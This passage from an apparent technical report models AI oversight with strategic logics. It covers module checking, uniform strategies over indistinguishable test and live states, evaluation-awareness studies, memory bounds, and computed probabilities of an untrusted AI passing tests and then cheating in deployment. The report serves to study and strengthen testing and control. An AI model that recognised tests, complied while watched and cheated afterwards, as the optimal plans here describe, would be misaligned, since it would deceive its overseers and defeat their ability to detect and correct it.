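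An overseer could similarly want the AI never to be certain that it is in real use. In the test-then-deploy example with recall, the first session could be test 1 or live, and the second could be test 2 or live. The third can only be live, because there are at most two tests. The overseer can therefore achieve this goal by deploying the AI after at most one test. If the modeller replaced the AI with one that sees the state, it would recognise the live state every time and the goal would look unattainable.

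### Module checking

In ATL, each agent has one strategy, which picks a single action at each point. *On the Complexity of ATL and ATL\* Module Checking* (Bozzelli and Murano, 2017) describes *module checking*, a method computer scientists developed in the late 1990s. The modeller divides the states into those where the system moves and those where its *environment* moves. In its own states, the environment can instead leave open any set of one or more next states. The system must meet its requirement for every possible environment. In a model of AI oversight, the overseer is the system and the untrusted AI is the environment. The two can no longer act at the same moment, so the modeller has to split each joint decision into a separate turn for each.

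A checker can represent all possible runs as a tree that branches at each choice. Each environment cuts off some branches, and the formula must be true in every tree that can result. The formulas are often in CTL, a temporal logic in which each temporal operator follows either **A** ("on every run") or **E** ("on some run").

*Module Checking of Pushdown Multi-Agent Systems* (Bozzelli, Murano and Peron, 2020) reports that researchers long believed module checking for CTL was a special case of ATL model checking. A later proof refuted this by identifying two features of module checking that ATL lacks. The environment's behaviour is *nondeterministic*, so an AI in that role may leave both complying and cheating open at the same point. It is also *irrevocable*, so the branches the environment cuts stay cut while the checker evaluates the whole formula. In ATL, a nested strategy quantifier starts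 the choice of strategies afresh.

Suppose the company wants a retest to remain possible from every live session. In CTL, this requirement is **A**G (live → **E**F test). It is true in the full tree of the four-state structure, where the AI may comply and the overseer may then call for a retest. But if the AI always cheats in live, no run from there reaches another test. Ordinary model checking of the full tree would therefore find the requirement met, while module checking would find that this AI violates it.

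Module checking adds nothing for plain safety. The formula **A**G safe is true for every environment exactly when it is true in the full tree, because cutting branches cannot introduce harm, so the formula means that harm is impossible.

The environment can also have limited information. In *New results on pushdown module checking with imperfect information* (Bozzelli, 2011), if two histories look the same to the environment, it must either cut both or keep both. An environment that cuts nothing satisfies this condition no matter how little it observes. So the AI's limits don't affect whether **A**G safe holds in module checking, just as they don't affect whether ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩G safe holds in ATL.

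Limits on the AI's information do affect **E**G safe, which says that at least one run stays safe. If this holds for every environment, no environment can force harm. In the test-then-deploy example, an AI that sees the state can rule out cheating in tests and complying in live, so that every remaining run ends in harm. An AI that sees only "a session" has to rule out the same actions in test 1 as in an immediate deployment, so at least one safe run always remains. If it leaves cheating open in its first session, a run through test 1 can end safely in off. If it allows only complying in its first session, an immediate deployment ends safely in done, even if the AI would cheat in a later session.

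Bozzelli's condition applies to the states that follow a move rather than to the move itself. Cheating leads to the state off in test 1 but to harm in live. If off and harm look different to the AI, it can cut one and keep the other, as if it knew whether it was in a test. To prevent this, the modeller can give both states the same observation, and do the same for the two states that follow complying. ATL avoids this problem because its uniformity condition applies directly to actions.

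Limited information also makes module checking harder. For a fixed CTL formula, it takes polynomial time in the size of the module if the environment has complete information, but exponential time in the worst case if the environment does not.

### When to leave the AI unrestricted

The unrestricted opponent is the better choice when the company wants a guarantee for the overseer and cannot rule out that the AI remembers earlier sessions or randomises. If the AI has recall, the verdict is the same as with an informed AI, and the modeller doesn't need a logic that restricts the AI to uniform strategies. If the AI randomises, the unrestricted version shows whether harm is possible, but not how likely it is.

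If ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩G safe holds, the result requires no assumption about what the AI sees or remembers. It still depends on the list of actions, because an "unrestricted" AI is free to choose only among the actions in the model. An actual AI may have options that the modeller left out, such as the *pretend* action of Kovařík and colleagues.

If the formula is false, the reason may be a run that the real AI could never produce. The modeller can check by examining the run that defeats a particular overseer strategy. If the overseer deploys the AI without testing it, the harmful run contains a single decision to cheat, which any AI could make, so no assumption about memory will make this strategy work. If the overseer tests once and then deploys, the AI in the harmful run complies during the test and cheats after deployment, although its observation is the same both times. A restricted model can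 change the result here, but only if the company can defend the claims that the AI retains nothing from the test, not even a count, and that it always responds to the same observation in the same way. A company that samples its model's outputs at random cannot make the second claim.

When the AI is inside the brackets, a cautious modeller instead gives it perfect information and recall, because every limit on the AI makes ¬⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F harm easier to satisfy. If the formula is true even then, it is also true for an AI with less information or memory. In the test-then-deploy example the formula is false, because an AI that recognises live can force harm.

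## Encoding what the AI cannot tell apart

A modeller expresses that an AI cannot tell an audit from real use by giving the audit and real-use states the same observation and allowing the AI only uniform strategies, which prescribe the same action wherever the observation is the same. Without this restriction, the shared observation has no effect, because the model checker can still assign the AI a different action in each state.

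### The formal condition

Let obs(s) be what the AI sees in state s. Then s ~ s′ if obs(s) = obs(s′). States related by ~ must offer the AI the same actions. As before, a uniform memoryless strategy σ satisfies σ(s) = σ(s′) whenever s ~ s′. If the AI randomises, σ(s) gives a probability for each action, and these probabilities are the same in any s′ with s ~ s′.

For the test-then-deploy example, the observation function can look like this:

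| States | What the AI sees | Its actions |
|---|---|---|
| start | "not started" | wait |
| test 1, test 2, live | "a session" | comply, cheat |
| off, done, harm | "over" | wait |

Uniformity reduces a deterministic memoryless AI's plans for test 1, test 2 and live from eight to two. The plan that would force harm is one of the six it rules out.

Game theorists impose the same condition on decision trees. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines an *information set* as a group of decision points that a player cannot tell apart, and every point in it must offer the same actions. An information set doesn't record whether the player never saw the difference between the points or saw it and forgot. Strategic logic separates these two cases by using ~ for what the AI sees and the strategy type for what it remembers.

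The requirement that states the AI cannot tell apart offer the same actions often exposes a flaw in the tests. If the AI can send a real payment in the live state but has no payment tool in the tests, the modeller must either give the states different observations or add the payment action to the tests and specify what follows it. If the test returns a fake receipt, the modeller must also assign an observation to the state after the payment. If the fake receipt looks different from a real one, the AI can tell from then on whether it is in a test.

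The AI may also recognise real use because no test resembles it. Tewolde and colleagues extend their testing problem to several scenarios, such as a self-driving car in the city, on the highway and off-road. The car can see which scenario it is in but not whether it is being tested, so each scenario has its own observation and its own probability of bad behaviour. If the company never tests off-road driving, every off-road state is live, and the car can misbehave there without being caught in a test. A modeller can look for such gaps by grouping states by observation and checking whether any group contains live states but no test states.

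### Objective and subjective ability

Uniformity does not require the agent to know that its strategy will work. Objective ability requires a uniform strategy to succeed only from the actual state s, while subjective ability requires it to succeed from every s′ ~ s.

A turn-based version of the game with two logs shows the difference between objective and subjective ability. The AI first tampers with one log, and the overseer then inspects one without seeing which was tampered with. Harm follows if the overseer picks the wrong log. Once the AI has tampered with log 1, the overseer has the objective ability to prevent harm, because the strategy "inspect log 1" works. The overseer lacks the subjective ability, because the same strategy fails in the state where the AI tampered with log 2, and the overseer cannot tell the two states apart. Before the AI moves, the overseer has neither ability,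 since a uniform strategy inspects the same log in both cases.

The subjective reading is therefore the cautious one for an overseer, though not for an untrusted AI. A safe strategy that the overseer could find only by luck offers little protection.

The two readings agree wherever an agent can identify the current state, as the AI can at start in the test-then-deploy example. They differ in live, where the AI can objectively force harm by cheating but lacks the subjective ability to do so, because cheating in test 1 would get it switched off. This affects requirements such as "the AI never reaches a state from which it can force harm". The overseer violates this requirement on the objective reading by deploying the AI at all, but on the subjective reading a memoryless AI never violates it, even in a run where it goes on to do harm.

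### How much harm a blind AI can do

To calculate the probability of harm, the modeller restores the random draws of the test-then-deploy example and lets the AI randomise. The calculations below follow from the example's probabilities and are not published results.

A memoryless AI that sees only "a session" has one choice to make, the probability p of cheating in any session. Let q = 1 − p be the probability that it complies. To do harm, it must pass every test it faces and then cheat in deployment:

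- with no test (probability 0.20), the chance is p;
- with one test (0.16), it is qp;
- with two tests (0.64), it is q²p.

The total chance of harm is

H(p) = p(0.20 + 0.16q + 0.64q²) = p − 1.44p² + 0.64p³.

The slope of this curve, 1 − 2.88p + 1.92p², is zero at p ≈ 0.546, where the chance of harm peaks at about 0.221. An AI that sees the label "test" or "live" can do harm with probability 1, so in this example hiding the label cuts the greatest possible chance of harm from 100% to about 22%.

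An AI that maximises its payoff has a slightly different aim, because it also gains something from behaving well in deployment. With the example's payoffs of 10 for bad behaviour there and 1 for good, its expected payoff is

U(p) = (10p + q)(0.20 + 0.16q + 0.64q²) = 1 + 7.56p − 12.32p² + 5.76p³.

This is greatest at p ≈ 0.447, where it is about 2.43. An AI that sees the label gets 10.

| Chance of cheating per session, p | Chance of being deployed | Chance of harm | Expected payoff |
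|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 2.21 |
| 0.447 | 0.48 | 0.216 | 2.43 |
| 0.546 | 0.40 | 0.221 | 2.39 |
| 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 2.17 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.00 |

The chance of harm hardly changes between p = 0.4 and p = 1. An AI that always cheats still does harm in 20% of cases, because the overseer deploys it without testing it in those cases. Most of the remaining risk in this example therefore comes from the overseer's procedure.

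The best p lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the AI does better by randomising. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) points out that a single agent with perfect recall never has a strict reason to randomise, even if it has imperfect information. Randomising helps here because the AI may face the same information set up to three times in one run. Its payoff is therefore a cubic in p, which can peak between 0 and 1. If the AI met each information set only once, its payoff would be linear in each probability.

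The AI has no reason to abandon this plan once it is in a session. Tewolde and colleagues use a test for this, called a *causal decision theory equilibrium*. It compares the values of single deviations, adding up the results over all the decision points where the AI might be, each weighted by the chance of reaching it. At p ≈ 0.447, switching once to cheating and switching once to complying both have a value of about 4.84, so the AI gains nothing from either.

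### What tests do to a misaligned AI

Tewolde and colleagues report that Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) distinguish two effects of such tests. Tests *screen* AIs, because one that cheats with some fixed probability becomes exponentially less likely to pass as the number of tests grows, while one that prefers good behaviour always passes. Tests also *discipline* AIs, because the risk of failing gives even a misaligned AI a reason to behave well most of the time or always.

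Suppose the company in the example initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI is misaligned. A misaligned AI with p ≈ 0.447 passes two tests with probability q² ≈ 0.31, so after two passes the company should lower its estimate to about 23%.

With a fixed number n of compulsory tests, the AI's expected payoff is (1 + 9p)qⁿ. Its best p is 0.44 with one test, 0.26 with two and 0 with nine or more, so with at least nine tests a misaligned AI never cheats, in tests or in deployment. In the original example, no number of extra tests could achieve this, because the overseer deploys the AI untested with probability 0.20. Always cheating is therefore worth at least 10 × 0.20 = 2, more than the 1 the AI gets from always complying. To discipline this AI fully, the company would have to reduce the chance of untested deployment to 10% or less.

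The two effects work against each other. With nine compulsory tests, a misaligned AI passes every one, so the company's estimate of the chance that the AI is misaligned stays at 50%. The company then deploys an AI that, if misaligned, behaves well only because it cannot tell that the tests are over. If it can tell, the testing has no benefit.

### Simulation games

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer generalised this situation to *simulation games*, in which one player can give up some utility to simulate the other before choosing an action. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) examines how much the simulator has to learn from the simulation. In *pure-strategy* simulation, she learns the exact action the other player will take, while in *mixed-strategy* simulation she learns only the probability of each action.

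The main example is a trust game. Alice can lend money to Bob's robot or walk out, which leaves both sides with 0. If she lends and the robot cooperates, each side gains 20. If it defects, she loses 100 and Bob gains 100. Without simulation, Alice walks out. Pure-strategy simulation at a cost of 2 allows an equilibrium that is better for both. Mixed-strategy simulation doesn't help, because Bob can submit a robot that cooperates only five times in six, which makes lending worth 0 to Alice on average. She then can't recover the cost of simulating, so she doesn't simulate, and both sides get 0, as they would without simulation.

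A test of an AI that makes a new random draw in each session is closer to the second kind. Passing shows what the AI did on one draw, and the next draw may differ. If the company could make the AI repeat the same draw in testing and deployment, one passed test would show what it does when deployed. In the test-then-deploy example, harm could then occur only when there was no test, so the chance of harm would be 0.20p, or at most 20%.

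Whether mixed-strategy simulation helps also depends on what the robot can tell apart. The paper proves that it cannot help in any game where the robot sees Alice's move before acting. It can help if Alice can also choose to trust the robot only partly and the robot cannot tell partial trust from full trust. With the paper's payoffs, Bob then mostly submits a robot that cooperates about 88% of the time, because at any lower rate Alice would switch to partial trust and he would earn less.

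### Can models recognise tests?

The value of testing in these models depends on the AI being unable to recognise a test. Tewolde and colleagues recall a case where this assumption failed, the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which software in some diesel cars detected emissions tests. Researchers call a language model's ability to recognise a test *evaluation awareness*.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked up to five closed questions about each, such as whether the conversation came from a benchmark. It reports *AUROC*, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen evaluation a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen piece of real use, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect recognition. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus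 4.6. Within each commercial model family, the newest model scored highest. None of the models tested is newer than March 2026, so current models may well do better.

These figures could be too high or too low. Li and colleagues regard them as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted, because the models were answering a direct question. That holds only if the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. The real-use transcripts came from public sources, so they may not resemble a company's own traffic. Models also raised many false alarms, labelling about half of the real coding sessions in a separate experiment as evaluations.

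Tests can be made much harder to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) took real coding tasks from the UK AI Security Institute's use of the coding assistant Claude Code and re-ran them in a simulated environment. They showed models one real and one simulated transcript and asked which was the evaluation. Most models did worse than chance, and the best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But the scenarios that gave models a chance to sabotage safety research still looked more like tests to every model than real use did.

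Souly and colleagues explain the difference by separating clues in the *environment*, such as an implausible tool response, from clues in the *task*. High-stakes tasks may look suspicious simply because companies rarely give them to models. A suspicious task doesn't invalidate the test if the same task also occurs in real use, since the AI would be just as suspicious there. In the formal model, such a task is an observation shared by test and live states. If the task occurs only in tests, the AI can behave well whenever it sees that task.

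How often a model *mentions* being tested is a poor measure of how well it recognises tests. In the same study, the Opus 4.5 preview raised the possibility in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it, against 26.5% and 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yet the Opus preview was slightly better at identifying the sabotage tests when asked. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, applied a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to six open models. At its best layer, the probe separated benchmark questions from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model, but at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign of awareness. Benchmark questions and chats also differ in subject and style, so a probe that separates them does not necessarily show that the model has drawn any conclusion about being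 tested. Still, a model's failure to mention a test is clearly weak evidence that it has not recognised one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes the same reservation about its own comparison, which found that the model mentioned being tested at similar rates in deployment and in all but one of its safety evaluations.

System cards, the safety documents that companies publish with their models, discuss whether a model can tell tests from real use. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability and that this result should be read alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude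 Opus 4.8* that Anthropic also tested that model in environments that the company believed the model could not distinguish from real use.

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) stresses that recognising a test is different from acting on it. It cites an earlier study in which only five of 25 models showed a compliance gap of more than 1% between the settings compared, and Anthropic found only modest behavioural effects in Sonnet 5. These findings help predict what today's models will do, but they don't justify giving test and live states the same observation. The observation function describes what the AI *could* condition its behaviour on, and nobody should assume that an untrusted model will ignore a clue it could use.

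### Replacing the blind with a noisy observation

The evidence suggests that the AI can tell tests from live use, but imperfectly. A modeller can represent this by splitting test 1, test 2 and live into two states each, one that "looks like a test" and one that "looks real". The AI sees only how the state looks. An additional agent, *nature*, picks this signal, and the modeller leaves nature unbound.

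This changes one of the verdicts from the previous section. An overseer could prevent harm from a deterministic, memoryless AI that saw only "a session" by running one test. Now the AI can follow the plan "comply if it looks like a test, cheat if it looks real". If the tests look like tests and deployment looks real, this plan does harm whatever the overseer's strategy, so harm is no longer preventable. Because the logic has no probabilities, the verdict is the same whether the signal is right 99% of the time or barely more often than chance.

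To measure the difference, let a be the probability that a test looks like a test, and b the probability that real use looks like a test. If the AI cheats with probability p₁ when it sees a test-like session and p₂ when it sees a real-looking one, then it cheats

- in a test with probability x = a·p₁ + (1 − a)·p₂,
- in deployment with probability y = b·p₁ + (1 − b)·p₂.

The chance of harm becomes

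y(0.20 + 0.16(1 − x) + 0.64(1 − x)²).

If a = b, the signal is useless and this reduces to the earlier formula. If a = 1 and b = 0, the AI effectively sees the label and can do harm with certainty.

Li and colleagues' results suggest rough values for a and b. Three of the newest models they tested correctly labelled evaluations at an average rate above 0.83, and models mislabelled about half of the real coding sessions as evaluations. The two rates come from different questions and transcripts, so combining them is only an illustration. With a = 0.83 and b = 0.50, the AI's most harmful plan is to cheat exactly when a session looks real. It then cheats in 17% of tests and 50% of deployments, and the chance of harm is 0.50 × 0.774 ≈ 0.39, up from 0.22 under a perfect blind. This plan also maximises the AI's expected payoff, which rises from 2.43 to about 4.26.

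Even this may understate the risk, because it fixes how readily the AI calls something a test. An untrusted model could choose its own threshold, and with so many false alarms it would do better to require stronger evidence of a test before complying. The table below allows for this by assuming that the AI's "this is a test" scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for tests and one for real use, spaced to match the measured AUROC. It treats Souly and colleagues' 62% as an AUROC of 0.62, since both measure how often a model ranks a test above real use.

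| How well the AI recognises tests (AUROC) | Where the value comes from | Greatest chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | perfect blind | 0.22 |
| 0.62 | best model on realistic coding tasks, Souly and colleagues | 0.30 |
| 0.76 | weakest models, Li and colleagues | 0.43 |
| 0.89 | strongest model, Li and colleagues | 0.61 |
| 1.00 | visible label | 1.00 |

These figures assume that the AI gets an independent signal in each session, but tests built from one template may all give the same signal. If both tests always give the same signal in the case with a = 0.83 and b = 0.50, the AI is fooled by neither test, and so passes both, with probability 0.83 instead of 0.83² ≈ 0.69. The chance of harm then rises from 0.39 to 0.43.

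## Choosing how much the AI remembers

The chances of harm calculated so far are for an AI that remembers nothing between sessions. An AI that remembers only that it has had a session before can do more harm, by behaving well in the first session and misbehaving later. The modeller therefore has to specify how much the AI remembers, and strategic logic offers five options. In the table, O is the set of possible observations.

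| Option | What the AI's action depends on | Formal object |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | the current observation | a function from O to actions |
| Bounded recall | the last k observations, counting the current one | a function from sequences of at most k observations to actions |
| m-state memory | the current observation and one of m memory states | a machine with m states |
| Finite memory | the same, with no limit on m | a machine with finitely many states |
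| Perfect recall | all observations so far | a function from all finite sequences of observations to actions |

The machine is a *transducer* with a set of memory states, one of which is the starting state, and two rules. When the AI observes o while the machine is in memory state s, the output rule G(s, o) gives the AI's action and the update rule T(s, o) gives the next memory state. A machine with one memory state is a memoryless strategy. *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* defines a separate semantics for each number m of memory states, so a modeller can check a formula for an AI with two memory states, then three, and so on.

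*Approximating Perfect Recall when Model Checking Strategic Abilities* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2022) treats memoryless, bounded-recall and perfect-recall strategies as one family, in which a strategy can use the last k observations. Memoryless strategies have k = 1, and perfect-recall strategies have no limit on k. The paper argues that any real system has only bounded recall because its memory is finite. *Tableau-based decision procedures for logics of strategic ability in multiagent systems* (Goranko and Shkatov, 2018) defines the same family but considers a finite machine the more realistic model of limited memory. The machine is the better choice for AI systems, because even a tiny store can hold one fact indefinitely, while a window of recent observations eventually drops it.

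### Windows and machines

Suppose the first message of a run shows whether a human is watching, and no later message does. A machine with two memory states can record this fact and act on it a million steps later. An AI with bounded recall remembers only its last k observations, so it loses the fact after k more. If runs can be arbitrarily long, no fixed k is large enough to prevent this.

A window can also support plans that a small machine cannot. Suppose every observation is either "busy" or "quiet", and the AI's plan is to act on what it saw ten steps ago. A window of 11 observations is enough. A machine needs at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 memory states, one for each possible combination of the last ten observations, because each of those observations will determine a later action.

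Every bounded-recall strategy is also a finite-memory strategy, because a sufficiently large machine can always replace a window of k observations. The machine needs at most one memory state for every sequence of fewer than k observations, but that number can be enormous. Belardinelli and colleagues show that converting a strategy from either form to the other can increase its size more than polynomially, and they conclude that the two forms are incomparable in general.

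A logic by Ågotnes and Walther (2009) limits memory by capping both how many different situations a strategy may give instructions for and how many of the latest states the strategy may take into account. The logic is strictly more expressive than ordinary ATL, so it can state claims about limited memory that no ATL formula can.

### How much memory it takes to outlast the tests

Suppose an AI makes no random choices and sees only "a session" each time, and the overseer runs n compulsory tests. To do harm, the AI must comply n times and then cheat. A machine needs n + 1 memory states for this plan. While the observation stays the same, the machine's memory state determines everything it does from then on. If a memory state recurs before the AI has cheated, the machine loops and the AI complies for ever.

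*Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* uses the same argument in a game where a player must wait a set number of rounds and then go. It proves that under imperfect information, each additional memory state lets a coalition win some game it could not win before. Under perfect information, where memory matters only for ATL\*, finite-memory strategies can achieve everything that perfect-recall strategies can.

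In the test-then-deploy example, this determines whether the overseer can prevent harm from a deterministic AI that sees only "a session":

| AI's memory states | Most tests it can pass before cheating | Can the overseer prevent harm? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | yes, by running at least one test |
| 2 | 1 | yes, by running both tests |
| 3 or more | 2 | no |

Windows of one, two and three observations give the same verdicts here, because the AI sees "not started" once and then only sessions. In general, n compulsory tests are safe against every such AI with at most n memory states. This bound is easy to exceed, because a few variables provide many memory states. An AI needs 1,001 memory states to outlast the 1,000 tests of the coding assistant described earlier, and ten yes-or-no variables provide 1,024.

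Every limit on the AI makes ¬⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F harm easier to satisfy, so the formula may hold when the AI has two memory states and fail when it has three. A modeller who has checked it for a small machine therefore cannot assume that it holds for a larger one.

An AI acting alone never needs unlimited memory to force harm in a structure where harm is permanent. It only has to track the set of states it might be in, and a structure with n states has at most 2ⁿ − 1 such sets. Two agents who see different things may need unlimited memory. *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* describes a game in which two partners each wait for a signal, which reaches them in the same round or one round apart. A partner who gets the signal in round v has to write out what a computer's memory contains after it has run a fixed computation for a matching number of steps. If the computation never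 repeats itself, any finite machine eventually runs out of different answers. Partners with perfect recall can work out the right answer from the number of rounds that have passed. For a team of instances, replacing "perfect recall" with "any finite machine" can therefore make a true ⟨⟨AI₁, AI₂⟩⟩ formula false.

### Context windows and scratchpads

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. If its context window holds at most 200,000 tokens and it retains nothing else, the model has something like bounded recall with k = 200,000, where each token is one step. A *scratchpad*, a fixed-length text field that the AI can rewrite, resembles an m-state machine whose memory states are the field's possible contents.

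The comparison with bounded recall fails if the window also contains the AI's own output. In the definitions above, a strategy depends on what the agent has observed, not on what it has done. An AI that saw only identical sessions therefore could not alternate between complying and cheating forever, whatever its window length k, because after k sessions the window would always look the same. An AI that can read its own last reply can alternate by doing the opposite of what it did last time. It can also keep a fact for the whole run by restating it in a new reply before the old one drops out of the window. In this case, the modeller should treat the window as a machine.

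A machine whose memory is its context window has a finite number of memory states, but the number is far too large to be a useful bound. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a window of 200,000 tokens has 100,000²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible contents, a 1 followed by a million zeros. An overseer who relied on running more tests than the AI has memory states would never finish. Even a scratchpad that holds a single token has 100,000 possible contents, enough to count 99,999 tests.

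A context window could limit an AI's memory if it held only what the AI was shown. A 200,000-token window would hold 200 sessions of 1,000 tokens each, and the AI could not tell the 250th identical session from the 300th. A company that wants to use this limit has to keep the AI's replies, and anything else the AI can write, out of later input.

For most systems the modeller therefore has two defensible options. If the company can show that nothing passes from one session to the next, the modeller can treat the AI as memoryless across sessions. If even one token gets through, the cautious choice is perfect recall. Small values of m are still useful for finding out how much memory a harmful plan would require. Files and other notes outside the model need to be modelled separately, because they are part of the state of the world and not part of the strategy.

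### Limiting the complexity of the plan

A modeller can also limit how complicated a strategy is to describe. *Natural Strategic Ability*, by Jamroga, Malvone and Murano, represents a strategy as an ordered list of condition-action rules, and the agent follows the first rule whose condition holds. The paper replaces the ATL operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ with ⟨⟨A⟩⟩^≤k, which means that coalition A has a strategy of complexity at most k. For a ticket machine, ⟨⟨customer⟩⟩F ticket could be true even if the simplest way to get a ticket involved millions of rules, whereas ⟨⟨customer⟩⟩^≤10 F ticket requires a strategy simple enough for a customer to follow. The paper suggests that in an election it may be enough to show that no *simple* scheme lets a voter sell a vote, because most voters could not carry out a complicated one.

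In a memoryless natural strategy, conditions describe only the current state. In one with recall, they are *regular expressions*, which are patterns for whole sequences of states. Here is the plan "comply in the first session and cheat in the second":

1. ⊤\* · session · session → cheat
2. ⊤\* → comply

The symbol ⊤ matches any state, the star allows any number of repetitions, and the dot joins one part of the pattern to the next. The first rule applies when the last two states were both sessions. The last rule must prescribe an action that is always available, so "comply" also stands for waiting when there is no session. *Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2024) measures a plan's complexity by counting the symbols in its conditions, excluding parentheses, which gives 8 for this plan. Each additional test adds 2, so a plan that outlasts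 1,000 tests has a complexity of 2,006. The paper's rules can also assign probabilities to actions, such as cheating in a session with probability 0.546.

A strategy with a short description can still need a large memory. The condition "the observation ten steps ago was busy" takes 24 symbols, but the machine that carries it out needs the 1,024 memory states calculated above. Jamroga and colleagues prove that the smallest machine equivalent to a list of rules can be exponentially larger than the list.

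The conditions must also use only labels that the AI can see. If a rule could mention the label "live", the AI would know when it was in real use, and the shared observation would have no effect.

A limit on complexity is hard to defend for an untrusted language model. Jamroga and colleagues developed natural strategies for people and simple devices such as sensors, and accept that the usual definition of a strategy may suit a machine with extensive computing power. The limit is more useful for the overseer. The formula ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩^≤k G safe means that the overseer has a procedure of complexity at most k that keeps the system safe, which the company's staff could plausibly carry out.

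*A Model Checker for Natural Strategic Ability* (2024) explains that a coalition's limit applies to the sum of its members' strategies. Two copies of an AI that follow the same list of rules therefore count twice towards the limit, even though only one plan had to be devised. According to *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (2026), the practical difficulty in checking such formulas is finding a strategy within the limit.

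### How memory changes the chance of harm

The verdicts on preventing harm assume a deterministic AI. If we restore the random draws in the test-then-deploy example and let the AI randomise, its memory changes how likely harm is. The figures below follow from the example's probabilities and are not published results.

An AI that sees only "a session" and remembers nothing does harm with probability 0.221 at most, as calculated earlier. Suppose it also knows whether it has had a session before, but not how many. It can then cheat with probability p₁ in its first session and p₂ in any later one, and the chance of harm is

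0.20p₁ + 0.16(1 − p₁)p₂ + 0.64(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)p₂.

For any fixed p₂, this is linear in p₁, so the most harmful p₁ is 0 or 1. Cheating at once gives 0.20. Complying at first gives 0.80p₂ − 0.64p₂², which peaks at exactly 0.25 when p₂ = 0.625.

An AI that counts its sessions can use the plan from the earlier comparison of claims, complying twice and then cheating, which does harm with probability 0.64. Its other options, cheating in the first session or in the second, succeed with probability 0.20 and 0.16 respectively.

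| What the AI knows | Most harmful plan | Chance of harm | Greatest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| only that it is in a session | cheat with probability 0.546 each time | 0.22 | 2.43 |
| whether it has had a session before | comply first, then cheat with probability 0.625 | 0.25 | 2.87 |
| how many sessions it has had | comply twice, then cheat | 0.64 | 6.76 |
| whether the session is a test | cheat in deployment | 1.00 | 10.00 |

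The last column uses the example's payoffs. For an AI that knows only whether it has had a session before, the plan with the highest payoff has a slightly lower p₂, about 0.57.

Knowing there was an earlier session adds little, because the AI still has to guess whether its second session is a test. But "one bit of memory" can also mean a two-state memory that the AI may update at random. The AI can then start in a state in which it always complies and, after each session, move with probability 0.75 to a state in which it cheats with probability 0.75. This gives it a 0.27 chance of doing harm. A modeller should therefore say whether the AI's memory is a fixed record of events or something the AI can write to as it likes.

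The figure of 0.64 comes from the overseer's procedure. An AI that counts but cannot recognise a test does harm only if it correctly guesses the number of tests, so its best chance equals the probability of the most likely number. The company can reduce this chance by making the number less predictable. If it runs a first test with probability 2/3 and, after that test, a second with probability 1/2, then zero, one and two tests are equally likely, and the AI succeeds at most one time in three. An AI with no memory can also succeed one time in three by always cheating. The company therefore no longer has to make any claim about the AI's memory, though it still has to show that tests look like real use. However, if the AI really does forget, the risk is 0.33 instead of 0.22.

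### Memory that the overseer cannot read

So far we have considered how much the AI remembers, but not whether anyone else can read what it remembers. In a chat product, both the AI and the overseer may see the whole conversation. Many language models also reason privately before they reply, and standard chat interfaces discard that reasoning after each turn.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, examine what such an AI cannot do. They define a *public-only agent* as one whose reply y depends only on the public transcript H and the latest message x. Formally, y is drawn from a probability distribution π(· | H, x). They then consider games in which the agent must choose a secret, keep it and answer questions about it truthfully, as the host does in the word-guessing game Hangman. The host should meet two conditions:

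- *Hidden-state consistency*: all of the host's replies fit one fixed secret.
- *Public underdetermination*: until the rules of the game settle the answer, the transcript leaves at least two secrets possible.

Their theorem is that no public-only agent can guarantee both. With two words as an example, the proof goes like this:

1. Suppose the transcript so far fits both "planet" and "puzzle". The player asks whether the word contains an A.
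2. If the secret is "planet", a consistent host must say yes. If it is "puzzle", the host must say no.
3. The transcript and the question are the same in both cases, so a public-only agent has the same probability of saying yes in both.
4. No single probability makes "yes" certain in one case and "no" certain in the other, so the agent must fail for at least one of the words. Randomising doesn't help.

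#### The forked conversations

To test this on real models, Baldelli and colleagues had each model host a game for four turns, then continued the conversation in separate branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its secret. In each of the others they asked whether the secret was a particular candidate. There were five candidates, including the revealed secret, and all of them fitted the conversation. A model passed if it had not given the secret away earlier, confirmed the revealed secret and rejected the other four candidates. The second game was a medical exercise in which the model played a patient with a hidden illness. The team tested two sizes each of the open models GPT-OSS and Qwen3, running each combination of model, memory system and game 50 times.

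| What the model keeps between turns | Pass rate, Hangman | Pass rate, hidden illness |
|---|---|---|
| the public transcript | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| the transcript and one of four retrieval memories | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| all its earlier private reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
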